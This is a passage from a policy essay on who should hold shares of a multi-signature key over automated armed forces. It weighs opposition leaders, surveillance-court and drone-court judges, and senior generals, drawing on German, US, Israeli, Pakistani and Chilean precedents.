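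Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, finds that most countries that require prior legislative consent let the government act first when danger is imminent, but require it to seek approval promptly afterward. Deeks argues that legislators have much more influence if they vote beforehand, because a later vote to withdraw troops can look unpatriotic or weak.

SWP's *When Germany Sends Troops Abroad* (2013) reports that the Bundestag approved more than 70 deployment requests between 2005 and September 2013 and rejected none, deciding urgent ones within days. This is good evidence that requiring prior approval need not paralyze an army, but poor evidence that a majority vote restrains the government, because a German chancellor normally leads the majority. Governments may also have dropped or narrowed plans they expected the Bundestag to reject, and a count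 of votes would not show this.

Parliaments sometimes refuse to authorize force. In 2013 the British government asked the House of Commons to support military action in Syria and lost by 285 votes to 272, after 30 Conservatives joined the Labour opposition. But only convention required the government to seek Parliament's approval, and in 2018 it struck Syrian chemical weapons sites without consulting Parliament first.

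The Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, explains in *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025) that German deployments need parliament's approval even when they defend a NATO ally. If an enemy attacks Germany itself, or is about to, parliament can instead declare a "state of defense", which authorizes the use of the armed forces at home and abroad.

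If the Bundestag cannot meet in time, a smaller Joint Committee can make that declaration and take over parliament's powers. *Article 53a of the Basic Law* gives two-thirds of the committee's seats to Bundestag members, in proportion to party strength, and one-third to the Bundesrat, which represents the states. The Bundestag members on the committee may not be government ministers. Each state chooses one committee member and cannot tell that member how to vote. The government must tell the committee in peacetime about its plans for a state of defense, so that members know about them before an emergency.

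The Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Gemeinsamen Ausschusses gemäß Artikel 53a des Grundgesetzes* (2025) lists 17 nominees from the governing parties and 15 from the opposition for the 32 Bundestag seats on the Joint Committee. The 16 states add one member each, for a total of 48. Under the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), a declaration needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all members. If everyone votes, that is 32 votes, so the governing parties need 15 of the 16 state members or some opposition votes.

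This threshold also falls when members are absent, but never below 25 votes. If the governing parties had the support of only eight state members, they would have exactly 25 votes, which would be enough only if at least 11 of the other 23 members were absent. Keeping 11 members away would be much harder for a plotter than cutting off two holders on a council of seven. But Germany has never declared a state of defense, so nobody knows how quickly 48 politicians could gather and decide under attack.

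### Eight people who receive notice

The US equivalent is smaller and weaker. The Gang of Eight consists of the two parties' leaders in each house and the most senior member from each party on each house's intelligence committee. When a covert operation is especially sensitive, the law lets a president inform these eight instead of the full committees.

The same law requires notice to the committees but not their approval before an intelligence operation begins. A member who objects can complain to the president, but often cannot tell colleagues or the public. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he felt unable to evaluate the program fully, let alone endorse it. A key holder in his position could have withheld a signature, but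 would have had just as little information on which to base the decision.

Presidents do not always even notify congressional leaders before using force. Before US aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the White House informed the Republican leaders. It said it also spoke to the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, but did not reach the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, until afterward. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said he learned of the strikes from social media. In January 2026, the administration told none of the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of both intelligence committees) before US forces captured Venezuela's president, a decision Trump defended by saying that Congress tended to leak.

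Neither lapse clearly broke the law, because the eight-person procedure covers covert action and these were open military operations. Under the War Powers Resolution, presidents are supposed to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", which leaves them considerable discretion. They would have none if the machines required an opposition leader's signature before acting. Presidents would still worry about leaks, but seven holders can keep a secret more easily than hundreds of legislators can.

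### Do reserved seats produce dissent?

Many US agencies have partisan-balance rules, which limit how many members can come from one party. Presidents could in theory comply by appointing people from the other party who agree with them. In *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel tested whether the rules still make a difference by estimating the ideology of hundreds of appointees to 23 agencies from their campaign donations. They found that the rules made agencies more ideologically diverse. As liberals and conservatives sorted themselves into separate parties, presidents had fewer sympathetic members of the other party to choose from.

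These results suggest that a seat reserved for the other party would usually go to somebody with different views. They don't show how that person would vote on a military order, especially under threat. A balance rule also cannot force a president to fill the other party's seats. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, was left with only two members, both Republicans.

An opposition leader will not necessarily dissent, either. *Party Politics at the Water's Edge* (Wagner et al., 2018) examined European parties' positions and votes on military missions and found that support was strongest on the center-right and weakest on the far left, with the far right in between. A center-right opposition leader may therefore readily approve a deployment proposed by a center-left government. On a command council, this readiness helps when the order is needed, but a plotter could also get the leader's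 signature by presenting a coup as an ordinary security operation.

David Fontana makes a broader case for reserved powers in *Government in Opposition* (2009). Many constitutions written or revised in recent decades let parties that lost an election exercise some government powers, for example by leading committees or starting investigations. Fontana argues that this gives the losers a stake in the system and restrains the winners even when one party controls every branch and the traditional separation of powers does little. But most of these powers let the opposition examine or delay what a government does, and few would let it stop an army within minutes.

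### Who is the opposition?

In a two-party system, the opposition party's senators or representatives can elect the person who holds its share. Multiparty systems need a more careful definition of the opposition. If it included every party without ministers, a government ally could qualify, as the Sweden Democrats would have after Sweden's 2022 election, when they had no ministers but supported the government under a written agreement. A better test might be whether a party voted against the government's formation or its last budget, although small parties could still change sides in return for favors.

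British law recognizes the leader of the largest opposition party in the House of Commons as Leader of the Opposition, and that person could hold the opposition's share. The same rule in Germany would currently give the share to the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which the other parties distrust. They could let the whole parliament choose the holder instead, but then the majority could reject any opponent it disliked.

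The Bundestag already requires members of the panel that oversees the intelligence services to win the votes of a majority of the chamber. Das Parlament reported that candidates from two opposition parties, the AfD and the Left, failed to get a majority, so the panel began work with six members. In May 2026 the AfD nominated its two candidates again, according to the Bundestag's *Wahl von Mitgliedern des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes* (2026). The majority may have good reasons to keep secrets from a party it considers extremist, but a government planning a coup could give the same reasons for excluding any serious opponent.

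Opposition parties could instead divide one share among themselves. Suppose three opposition leaders each approve 2% of wrongful orders and 70% of needed ones, and any two of them can use the share. If they decide independently, together they approve 0.12% of wrongful orders and 78% of needed ones, which is better on both counts than one leader. No single party could sell the signature or withhold it alone. But parties at opposite ends of politics may find it hard to agree quickly, and two of the three leaders would have to be reachable.

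Each party's legislators should choose by secret ballot who holds the party's share, without needing approval from the government or the majority. The rule should also set the list of qualifying parties at the start of each parliament. Otherwise a president could have some loyal legislators leave the governing party, call themselves the opposition and claim the share just before a coup.

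## Should judges approve military action in advance?

Federal judges have fewer reasons than party leaders to help or hinder a president. They serve for life, never stand for election, and the president cannot dismiss them. But they usually rule on something the government has already done, after hearing both sides. A judge who held a share of a command key would have to rule beforehand and in secret, often after hearing only from the people who want the order signed. American judges have approved surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists in this way since Congress created a special court for it in 1978.

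### How the surveillance court works

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court describes its usual procedure as follows:

1. A federal officer prepares an application to watch a particular target, and the attorney general approves it.
2. The government sends the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling.
3. A lawyer on the court's staff questions the government about the draft and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge on duty that week.
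4. The judge indicates whether to approve the request, ask for more facts, add conditions, hold a hearing or refuse. The government can then revise the application or drop it.
5. The judge rules on the final version.

The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* requires the judge to find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using or about to use the phone line or other facility in question. The judge also checks the rules that limit what agencies may keep about Americans. An order against an American lasts at most 90 days.

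The chief justice chooses the court's 11 members from the district judges, for terms of up to seven years. They take turns on duty. The court does not tell the government who the next duty judge is until after the deadline for draft requests, so officials can't time a request to reach a sympathetic judge.

Normally only the government argues before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, because the target does not know about the case. Chin's *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* calls the court an anomaly among federal courts for this reason. When an application raises a new or significant legal question, the judge must appoint an outside adviser unless the judge finds that inappropriate, but most applications depend on questions of fact. Companies that receive orders can contest them. Yahoo lost such a case in 2008, and a company whose name remains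 secret won changes to its order in 2022. If a judge refuses a request, the government can appeal to a three-judge court of review, which did not need to meet until 2002, according to the Federal Judicial Center.

In an emergency, the attorney general can start surveillance before getting a court order, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, or the seven days pass without an order, the surveillance must stop and the government generally can't use the results as evidence. Copying this rule for a command key would be dangerous. Officials can discard a recording afterward, but someone could use the armed forces to seize the government and arrest the judge before the seven days are up.

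### Does the court ever refuse?

Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court denied 11 of the 33,900 requests that agencies made between 1979 and 2012, according to Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* The privacy group EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022* lists more than 15,000 applications before 2003 and no rejections. The judges also rarely changed what the government asked for, modifying 533 of more than 35,000 requests up to 2013, according to the Federal Bar Association (2016).

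The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports that the court received 257 proposed applications in 2025. Judges granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so they changed or refused 39%. This share can't be compared directly with the older figures, which counted only final applications, after the government had fixed or withdrawn those a judge disliked. By the older method, the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025 and modified eight of them.

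Clarke argues that a high approval rate proves very little, because agencies choose which requests to make. They know from experience what the judges will accept, and losing wastes their time and hurts their reputation. Suppose an agency would like to watch 100 people, 80 of whom meet the legal standard. It would ask a strict court for 80 orders and a court that approves anything for 100, so both courts would approve every request they receive.

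Judges approve ordinary criminal wiretaps almost as often, granting 99.93% of the 50,419 requests that Clarke counts from 1968 to 2012. Clarke accepts that critics could credibly object that those judges are rubber stamps too. But a defendant can usually challenge a criminal wiretap at trial, which gives investigators another reason to be careful.

In March 2026, the surveillance court's former chief judge said that its judges often make agencies modify their requests (Swift (2026), in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). The 2025 figures support this. Neither approvals nor modifications show how many requests the judges should have refused. Finding that out requires comparing the applications with the government's own files.

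### What the judges were not told

The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the FBI's applications to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. Between October 2016 and June 2017, four judges had each approved one application, first the original and then three renewals. In December 2019, the inspector general reported at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications.

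The FBI had not told the judges that Page had been an approved CIA contact for several years and had told the CIA about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. It also did not disclose that the main source for a set of damaging reports had contradicted parts of them. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" for the CIA and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The Justice Department conceded that at least the last two applications had lacked probable cause.

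A judge who hears only one side can test its reasoning but can't easily discover a fact that it leaves out. Having four judges review the case in succession did not solve this problem, because they all relied on the same agency. Partisanship doesn't explain the failure either, since Republican presidents had appointed all four judges and the target had advised a Republican candidate.

The Page case was unusually bad, but the inspector general also reviewed 29 other applications and found supporting files missing for four and apparent errors in the other 25. The Justice Department later told the court that only two of the errors were material and that neither made an order invalid. A 2024 law requires the attorney general to issue procedures for checking that applications against Americans are accurate and complete. It also requires renewal applications against Americans to go to the judge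 who handled the original application, where practicable.

On a command council, the president's staff would write both the order and the briefing. Suppose four members are loyal to the president and an order needs five votes. If the judge has a 10% chance of approving a wrongful order, 27% of the wrongful orders the president wants pass. If a misleading briefing raises the judge's chance of approval to 50%, 60% pass.

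### One approval for 350,000 targets

The court also approves rules that cover many targets at once. Under Section 702, which Congress added to the surveillance law in 2008 and which concerns foreigners abroad, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit procedures each year for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. The judge decides whether the procedures comply with the law and the Constitution, but doesn't rule on individual targets. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), whereas the court's individual orders for electronic surveillance covered fewer than 1,000 people.

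The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court says it has required substantive changes to every Section 702 surveillance application since 2015. But people can break the rules the court approves. An opinion the government released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches by FBI staff, including searches for people arrested at protests. The court learned of such violations largely from the government's own reports.

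Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), orders already in force continue until they expire, the court still supervises them, and agencies can still apply for individual orders under the older part of the law. The court reportedly approved the latest procedures in March, so collection could continue until about March 17, 2027. In November, two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing to renew the power before the new Congress met (Sledge (2026), *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*), but its renewal was still unsettled in early December. Standing orders to automated forces could also outlive the law that authorized them, unless that law made them expire with it.

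### The drone court

In September 2011, a US drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda leader whom the United States had never charged with a crime. The case led to calls for a court that would approve such killings in advance. HuffPost reported that Senator Angus King raised the idea in February 2013 at John Brennan's confirmation hearing for CIA director. Senator Dianne Feinstein and the former defense secretary Robert Gates were also open to it.

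Johnson (2013), the Pentagon's former top lawyer, was more skeptical in *A "Drone Court"*. He granted that judges with life tenure would make the process more independent and rigorous, and would set an example for other countries. But he argued that the court would hear only from the government and approve nearly everything, so critics would soon call it a rubber stamp. James Robertson, who had served on the surveillance court, and Michael Mukasey, a former judge and attorney general, publicly opposed the idea. Johnson expected many judges to resent giving "top cover" to officials who wanted to share the blame for killing someone.

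Johnson also went through the government's four conditions for killing an American citizen:

- The target is a senior al-Qaeda leader who is planning to kill Americans.
- The threat is imminent.
- Capture is not feasible.
- The operation complies with the laws of war.

Johnson thought a court could plausibly decide only the first of the four questions. The last depends on details such as the choice of weapon, which commanders decide on the spot. The answers to the other two can change by the minute, and Johnson had seen the chances of capturing one target change several times in a single night. If officials had to return to a judge after each change, they might stop reassessing. A rule that applied only to citizens could also discourage officials from finding out who was in a training camp before bombing it.

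Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies", which rules out giving the president legal advice. Surveillance orders avoid this objection because they resemble search warrants, which judges have always issued after hearing only one side. Johnson saw no similar tradition of judges authorizing attacks on an enemy. He also thought that Congress could not transfer part of the president's command to another branch.

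A judicial share for deployments inside the United States might be easier to defend. Machines that patrol a city would stop, search and detain people, and courts already rule on stops, searches and detentions. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that the surveillance court decides a real case when it approves Section 702 procedures, even though no individual target is before it. But an order covering a whole city is much broader than a warrant.

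Congress could instead give a share to a judge acting as an individual rather than as a court. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed judges to sit on a commission that writes sentencing guidelines. The Constitution does not explicitly bar judges from holding another federal office, as it does members of Congress. A judge acting as an individual could sign without having a case to decide, which a court needs. But after the *Slaughter* ruling, the president could probably remove a judge from such a council at will, whereas a judge signing as a court would have the protection of life tenure.

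### Review after the killing

Some critics of a drone court wanted judges to review strikes afterward instead. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told Congress in 2013 that relatives of the dead should be able to sue for damages. Such a suit would have two opposing parties and settled facts, and the judge would not have to keep up with a changing situation. Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, preferred advance review inside the executive branch. Expert lawyers would argue for and against each strike, but the president's own senior advisers would decide.

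Under existing law, American courts have offered little review of this kind. In 2010 a judge dismissed a suit by al-Awlaki's father that tried to prevent his son's killing. In 2014 another judge dismissed the family's claim for damages, although she rejected the government's argument that courts had no role. Vladeck's proposal would therefore need a new law.

Israel's Supreme Court went further in December 2006, in a case that two human rights groups had brought against the policy of killing suspected militants. The judges rejected the government's argument that courts should stay out of such matters, and held that these killings are neither always lawful nor always unlawful. The army needs well-founded information about who the target is and what they have done. It may not kill somebody it could arrest without too much risk, and the expected harm to bystanders must not be out of proportion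 to the military advantage. After each attack, an independent body must investigate whether the army identified the target correctly and whether the attack was justified. Courts can then review the investigators' work.

In writing the judgment, Aharon Barak also answered the objection that judges lack military expertise. He said that judges decide what the law requires, but on military questions they ask only whether a reasonable commander could have made the decision. A judge with a command share could use the same standard.

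Review afterward can be very slow. The groups filed their case in January 2002, and the killings continued while it was pending. That July, Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, and killed more than a dozen other people, including children. In 2011, an official commission found the harm disproportionate, blamed faulty intelligence and recommended no prosecutions. Slow review may still make an army more careful about its next strike, but it does much less against a coup, because the plotters may control the courts by the time a case begins.

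### What could a judge approve?

If a judge had to approve every order, a judge would see any wrongful order before it went out. But the surveillance court handles about five applications a week, usually with a week's notice, and no judge could keep up with the targets in a war. A judge could instead approve standing rules, as the court does under Section 702, and would have weeks to study them and hear an outside lawyer argue against them. Machines might also follow such rules more reliably than FBI staff did. However, the judge would never see the individual orders, and a machine can enforce a limit on place or time far more easily than a requirement that force be "proportionate".

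The table shows how a country might combine the two methods.

| Order | Main legal question | Time available | What the judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot down incoming missiles | Hardly any | Seconds or minutes | The rule, in advance |
| Repel an invasion | Is the country under attack? | Minutes or hours | The rule, in advance |
| Kill a named person abroad | Is this person a lawful target? | Days for identity, minutes for timing | The name, but not the timing |
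| Send forces into one of the country's own cities | Does a law allow it, and have its conditions been met? | Usually hours or days | Each order |
| Start a war abroad | Has the legislature authorized it? | Usually days or weeks | Each order |

A judge is probably most useful for domestic deployments, which are also the orders a plotter is most likely to need. Federal judges have already ruled within days on whether a president could lawfully send troops into US cities. A judge can hear from the mayor and the governor, and check a claim of widespread rioting against police reports and television pictures. A judge reviewing a secret strike in Yemen would have no similar sources. Starting a war abroad is a harder case, because American judges have usually refused to decide whether a president may do so.

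A third design has the judge decide only whether an order is lawful. This fits what judges are trained to do, and would turn Forethought's suggested court veto into a required signature. But that signature shouldn't count toward the number of approvals an order needs. If an order needs four approvals and the judge signs everything lawful, only three people have to think a lawful order is wise. It would be better to require approval from four of the other six keyholders, plus the judge's signature.

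Under the usual assumption that each officeholder approves 10% of wrongful orders and 90% of needed ones, that rule allows only 0.013% of wrongful orders. It also blocks 11% of needed orders, nearly always because the judge mistakenly refuses the certificate. If any two of three judges can supply the certificate, the rule blocks only 4.3% of needed orders.

### Who picks the judge?

The chief justice alone chooses the surveillance court's judges, and Republican presidents appointed all three chief justices who have had this power. Clarke, writing when the court was about 35 years old, noted that Republican presidents had appointed most of its judges throughout its history. He doubted that this explained the court's approval rate, since the judiciary as a whole approves criminal wiretaps just as readily. Letting one person choose the judges is riskier for a command key, because a plotter who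 won over that person could control every judicial signature.

A country could instead draw judges at random from the several hundred who sit in its district courts. The court could keep the schedule secret, so that nobody knew whom to threaten, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it in advance. Once the schedule was released, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that no official had changed it. The court would need to mix a random number into the schedule before computing the fingerprint, so that nobody could find the names by testing guesses.

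If one judge in five would approve a particular wrongful order, a randomly drawn panel of three that decides by majority would approve it about 10% of the time. But a president who can submit the order to a new judge each week has a 67% chance of getting approval within five weeks. A repeated request should therefore go back to the judge or panel that refused it, as requests to renew surveillance orders against Americans now return to the original judge.

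Panels have limits too. If 60% of judges would approve the order, a panel of three has a 65% chance of approving it, slightly higher than a single judge's. Panels also can't correct an error that all their members share. If a false briefing gives each of three judges an even chance of approving, the panel's chance is also even. A lawyer with access to the files and a duty to argue against the order would then probably help more than two extra judges.

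Even well-chosen judges are a safeguard only while they keep their posts. After General Pervez Musharraf seized power in Pakistan in 1999, his government required judges to swear an oath to the new order. The chief justice and several colleagues refused and lost their seats. In May 2000 the remaining judges upheld the coup on grounds of necessity and gave Musharraf three years to hold elections. If machines made every new judge wait several months for a valid key share, a plotter would gain nothing quickly by replacing judges, but could still threaten those already in office.

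## Should senior military officers hold a share?

Pakistan's judges could not stop General Musharraf because the army obeyed him. His coup is a reason to keep generals off a command council, but generals also know better than a judge or a Speaker what an order would make the forces do. Americans who think officers can restrain a president usually point to two episodes, in the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency and of Donald Trump's first term. Neither president gave the order that officials feared, so nobody knows whether officers would have been able to stop it.

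### What did Schlesinger tell the chiefs?

In July 1974, with Nixon close to impeachment, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, a civilian, spoke to General George Brown, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Schlesinger feared that the White House might send troops an order that bypassed the Pentagon. Brown took the message to the other chiefs, though nobody has produced a written copy of it.

Newspapers reported the instruction about two weeks after Nixon resigned. The OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, traces their reports to comments Schlesinger made at a press luncheon. President Gerald Ford thought it inexcusable to suggest that commanders might act illegally. In the New York Times story, according to TIME, an unnamed Pentagon official called the danger hypothetical, and Schlesinger said he had been careful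 not to interfere with the legal chain of command.

The historian Stanley Kutler argued in History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* that the story is untrue. He cites bland messages in which Brown asked commanders for more vigilance on August 8 and Schlesinger promised Ford the department's loyalty the next day. But some of the chiefs remembered a conversation. UPI's *Schlesinger worried Nixon might call out Marines* (1983) summarizes an article in which the reporter Seymour Hersh quoted one of them anonymously. That chief said they had looked at their fingernails in shock, and that if they agreed on anything, it was that Schlesinger was "coming unglued". The military writer Blaine Taylor quotes Admiral James Holloway, then head of the Navy, as recalling that Brown's hands shook while he read out his notes.

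Schlesinger probably did ask the chiefs for something, but the accounts disagree about what it was. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority* gives another version, based on his obituary.

| Account | What the chiefs had to do | Closest rule about keys |
|---|---|---|
| Hersh, in UPI | Tell Schlesinger at once about any White House order to use force | No extra signature, only a duty to report |
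| Schlesinger in 1991, in OSD Historical Office | Send him any White House order that had not come through him, and not act on it | Schlesinger must sign |
| Holloway, in Taylor | Carry out no order unless all the chiefs agreed | Every chief must sign |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | Clear any emergency order with Schlesinger or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger | Either man must sign |

Even the date of Schlesinger's instruction is uncertain. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls waiting in an underground launch center during a nuclear alert in October 1973, and places the instruction before that night.

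Schlesinger was in the chain of command between the president and the commanders, so he could reasonably ask that orders come through him. But he had no authority to block an order Nixon insisted on, and Nixon could have dismissed him. He had even less control over nuclear weapons, because the war room could send a launch order straight to the crews. Blair and his crewmate had never heard of Schlesinger's instruction.

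It is also unclear how real the danger was. Kutler found no evidence that Nixon or his staff considered using troops to stay in power. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, mentioned on August 2 that soldiers might have to surround the White House to protect the president. Kissinger called the idea nonsense, and Haig agreed.

### Milley's meeting and his testimony

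In a passage of *Peril* (2021) quoted by Coffee or Die, the reporters Bob Woodward and Robert Costa write that General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saw a need for "pulling a Schlesinger" to contain Trump. By then, officials were treating the disputed Schlesinger story as a precedent.

On January 8, 2021, two days after the riot at the Capitol, Speaker Nancy Pelosi called Milley to ask about Trump's power to launch nuclear weapons. Milley then held a meeting about launch procedures. According to the book, as quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Milley's Soft Coup*, he told the officers in charge of the war room not to take orders from anyone unless he was involved. Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021) records the milder account he gave under oath that September. He said he had met key members of his staff to refresh everyone's memory of the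 procedures, and had not tried to change them or insert himself in the chain of command.

The two accounts are closer than they look, because the book also has Milley telling the officers to follow the procedure and reminding them that he was part of it. *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?* (Greenberg and Jacobson, 2021) confirms that Pentagon guidelines include the chairman in the discussion before a nuclear attack. But reminding officers to call the chairman is different from telling them to wait for him. If nobody could reach Milley, the officers would have sent the president's order if they had heard only a reminder, but not if they had heard an instruction to wait. His testimony does not settle which they heard.

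Woodward and Costa also reported that Milley had secretly promised his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, a warning before any American attack. Milley testified that he called Li on October 30 and January 8 because intelligence suggested that China feared an attack. He said that eight people joined him on the first call and 11 on the second, and that he coordinated both with the defense secretary's staff. Christopher Miller, the acting secretary in January, denied authorizing a call, according to National Review. Both men could be right, since the staff could have coordinated a call that Miller never approved. When a House member asked about the promised warning, Milley did not deny it but described a weaker commitment than the book did. He said he had told Li that tensions would build up before any war and that "I'll probably give you a call" (Task & Purpose, *Milley defends call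 to ‘very nervous’ Chinese officials*).

Some of Trump's opponents were alarmed too. Alexander Vindman, a retired Army officer who had testified against Trump in his first impeachment, said Milley must resign if the report was true, because he had "usurped civilian authority" (The Washington Times (2021)).

No official finding has settled the matter. The Pentagon's inspector general closed a review in 2022 without recommending any punishment, according to Air Force Times. Two Republican senators complained that the office had given no details to support its decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered another inquiry in January 2025, partly to decide whether to lower Milley's retired rank. It was still open that May, and its findings do not seem to be public. President Biden had pardoned Milley in advance, so a federal criminal trial or court-martial is unlikely to settle it.

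### When must a soldier refuse?

American soldiers can be punished for disobeying lawful orders but not unlawful ones, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the rules for military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and soldiers who disobey it risk punishment if it was. The inference does not cover an obviously illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Soldiers who carry out an unlawful order can plead obedience as a defense, unless they knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

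Two cases show how American military courts decide whether a soldier should have obeyed an order. Lieutenant William Calley said he was following orders when his platoon killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968. A court-martial convicted him of murder, and in 1973 the highest military court upheld the conviction because anyone of ordinary sense would have known that killing unresisting captives was unlawful. Michael New, an Army medic, refused in 1995 to wear United Nations insignia on a mission to Macedonia, arguing that both the uniform and the deployment were illegal. The judge ruled that the order was lawful, and New received a bad-conduct discharge.

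A presidential order does not protect a subordinate. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a Navy captain liable for damages because he had seized a ship under President John Adams's instructions, which went further than the law Congress had passed.

These rules work better against a massacre than against a coup. An order to shoot prisoners is obviously unlawful, but an order to guard the legislature during a riot looks much the same whether or not the president plans to arrest its members. An officer who suspects such a plan must either obey or risk being tried for disobedience.

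A share would let an officer withhold a signature without first proving that the order was illegal. But if the president ordered the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to sign, a court might infer that the order to sign was lawful too, so the statute would have to protect refusal explicitly. It would also have to amend the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Under that act, the chairman outranks every other officer and is the president's principal military adviser, but may not command any forces.

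### Six lawmakers and a video

In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a video telling troops that they could and must refuse illegal orders. Trump called this seditious behavior, punishable by death. The Pentagon began investigating one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. In January 2026, Hegseth censured him and started proceedings to lower his retired rank and pension. In February, a grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers. A federal judge also blocked Kelly's punishment on free-speech grounds that month, and the Pentagon appealed the ruling.

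The lawmakers had described the law correctly. Critics objected that the lawmakers had named no particular order, and that a general reminder from politicians could lead troops to doubt lawful orders and face courts-martial for disobeying them. Supporters replied that troops need the reminder before an illegal order arrives, because they may then have only minutes to decide.

After seeing the video, the chairman, Dan Caine, asked the Joint Chiefs' top lawyer, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, for advice. According to Bertrand and Cohen in *Top lawyer for military joint chiefs told chairman that officers should retire*, Widmar answered that a commander who received an unlawful order should ask to retire, and should avoid resigning in protest or provoking a dismissal. Retiring keeps the officer out of politics and the crime, but it doesn't stop the order. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led US forces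 in Latin America, announced in October 2025 that he would retire after about a year in a job that usually lasts three. Reporters linked his decision to disagreement over the strikes on alleged drug boats, which continued after he left.

### The right to be wrong

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the classic argument for obedience in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Civilians should let officers run purely military matters as professionals, and in return officers should stay out of politics and carry out policies they dislike. Huntington called this objective control, in contrast to subjective control, in which a party or class makes the army safe by filling it with its own supporters. He made an exception for unlawful orders. Officers who doubt an order's legality should accept a court's ruling or, if there is no time for one, study the law and decide for themselves. This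 would support giving an officer a say on whether an order is legal, but not on whether it is wise.

Peter Feaver, who described the always/never dilemma, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Armed Servants* (2003). He treats civilian leaders as employers and officers as employees whose work they cannot fully observe. Officers may judge the risks of a war better than the president can, but the country has not chosen them to decide how much risk to accept. Civilians therefore have "a right to be wrong". In his view, an officer who inflates estimates, leaks plans or drags out preparations to prevent a war is shirking, even if the war is foolish. A full share would give officers a legal power to resist wars they thought foolish.

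But Feaver's argument depends on voters being able to remove civilians who are wrong. It is much weaker when the order would end elections, since nobody could then hold the president to account. Letting a general block a coup could therefore be consistent with the principle that generals may not veto an unwise war.

Andrew Milburn, a Marine officer, defended a wider check in his article *Breaking Ranks* (2010). He argued that officers must disobey even a legal order if it is likely to seriously harm the country, the military or their subordinates, and its benefits do not clearly outweigh that harm. He reasoned that officers have their own professional duties, as doctors do, and cannot leave moral judgments to a superior. But almost any disputed war could meet this test. A general who sincerely opposed a president's war would have no way to tell a duty to refuse from an ordinary political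 disagreement.

### A general without soldiers

According to *I Alone Can Fix It*, another book on Trump's last year in office, Milley feared that Trump would attempt a coup, and told fellow officers in January 2021 that it could not succeed without the military. He and the other chiefs reportedly agreed to resign rather than carry out illegal orders (Defense One, 2021). With automated forces, plotters would need the keys instead of the soldiers, so resigning would do much less. It would warn the public but also remove the officers most determined to refuse. Under a fixed threshold, an empty seat blocks an order only until the president finds a successor. A chairman with a share should therefore stay and withhold it, which is the opposite of Widmar's advice.

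Automation would make a disloyal general less dangerous in one respect. A general staging a conventional coup can rely on soldiers' habit of obedience, but machines that require four signatures would not act on one officer's order. The chairman would have to persuade other keyholders, most of them civilians, to sign.

On the other hand, a chairman who signed a wrongful order would have no subordinates who could refuse it. The chairman would also no longer hear the questions from junior officers and soldiers that help a general understand how an order looks to the people carrying it out. A general's share is therefore a poor replacement for the moral judgment of an army's members, especially since the general's career depends on the president. CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* counts at least 20 military and civilian defense leaders who lost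 or left their posts under Hegseth.

### Generals on the council in Chile and Myanmar

Augusto Pinochet's military government wrote Chile's 1980 constitution, which created a National Security Council. Its voting members were the president, the heads of the Senate and the Supreme Court, and the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police. The commanders outnumbered the other members four to three. A 1989 reform, shortly before civilians returned to power, made the split four to four by adding the comptroller general, the state's chief auditor.

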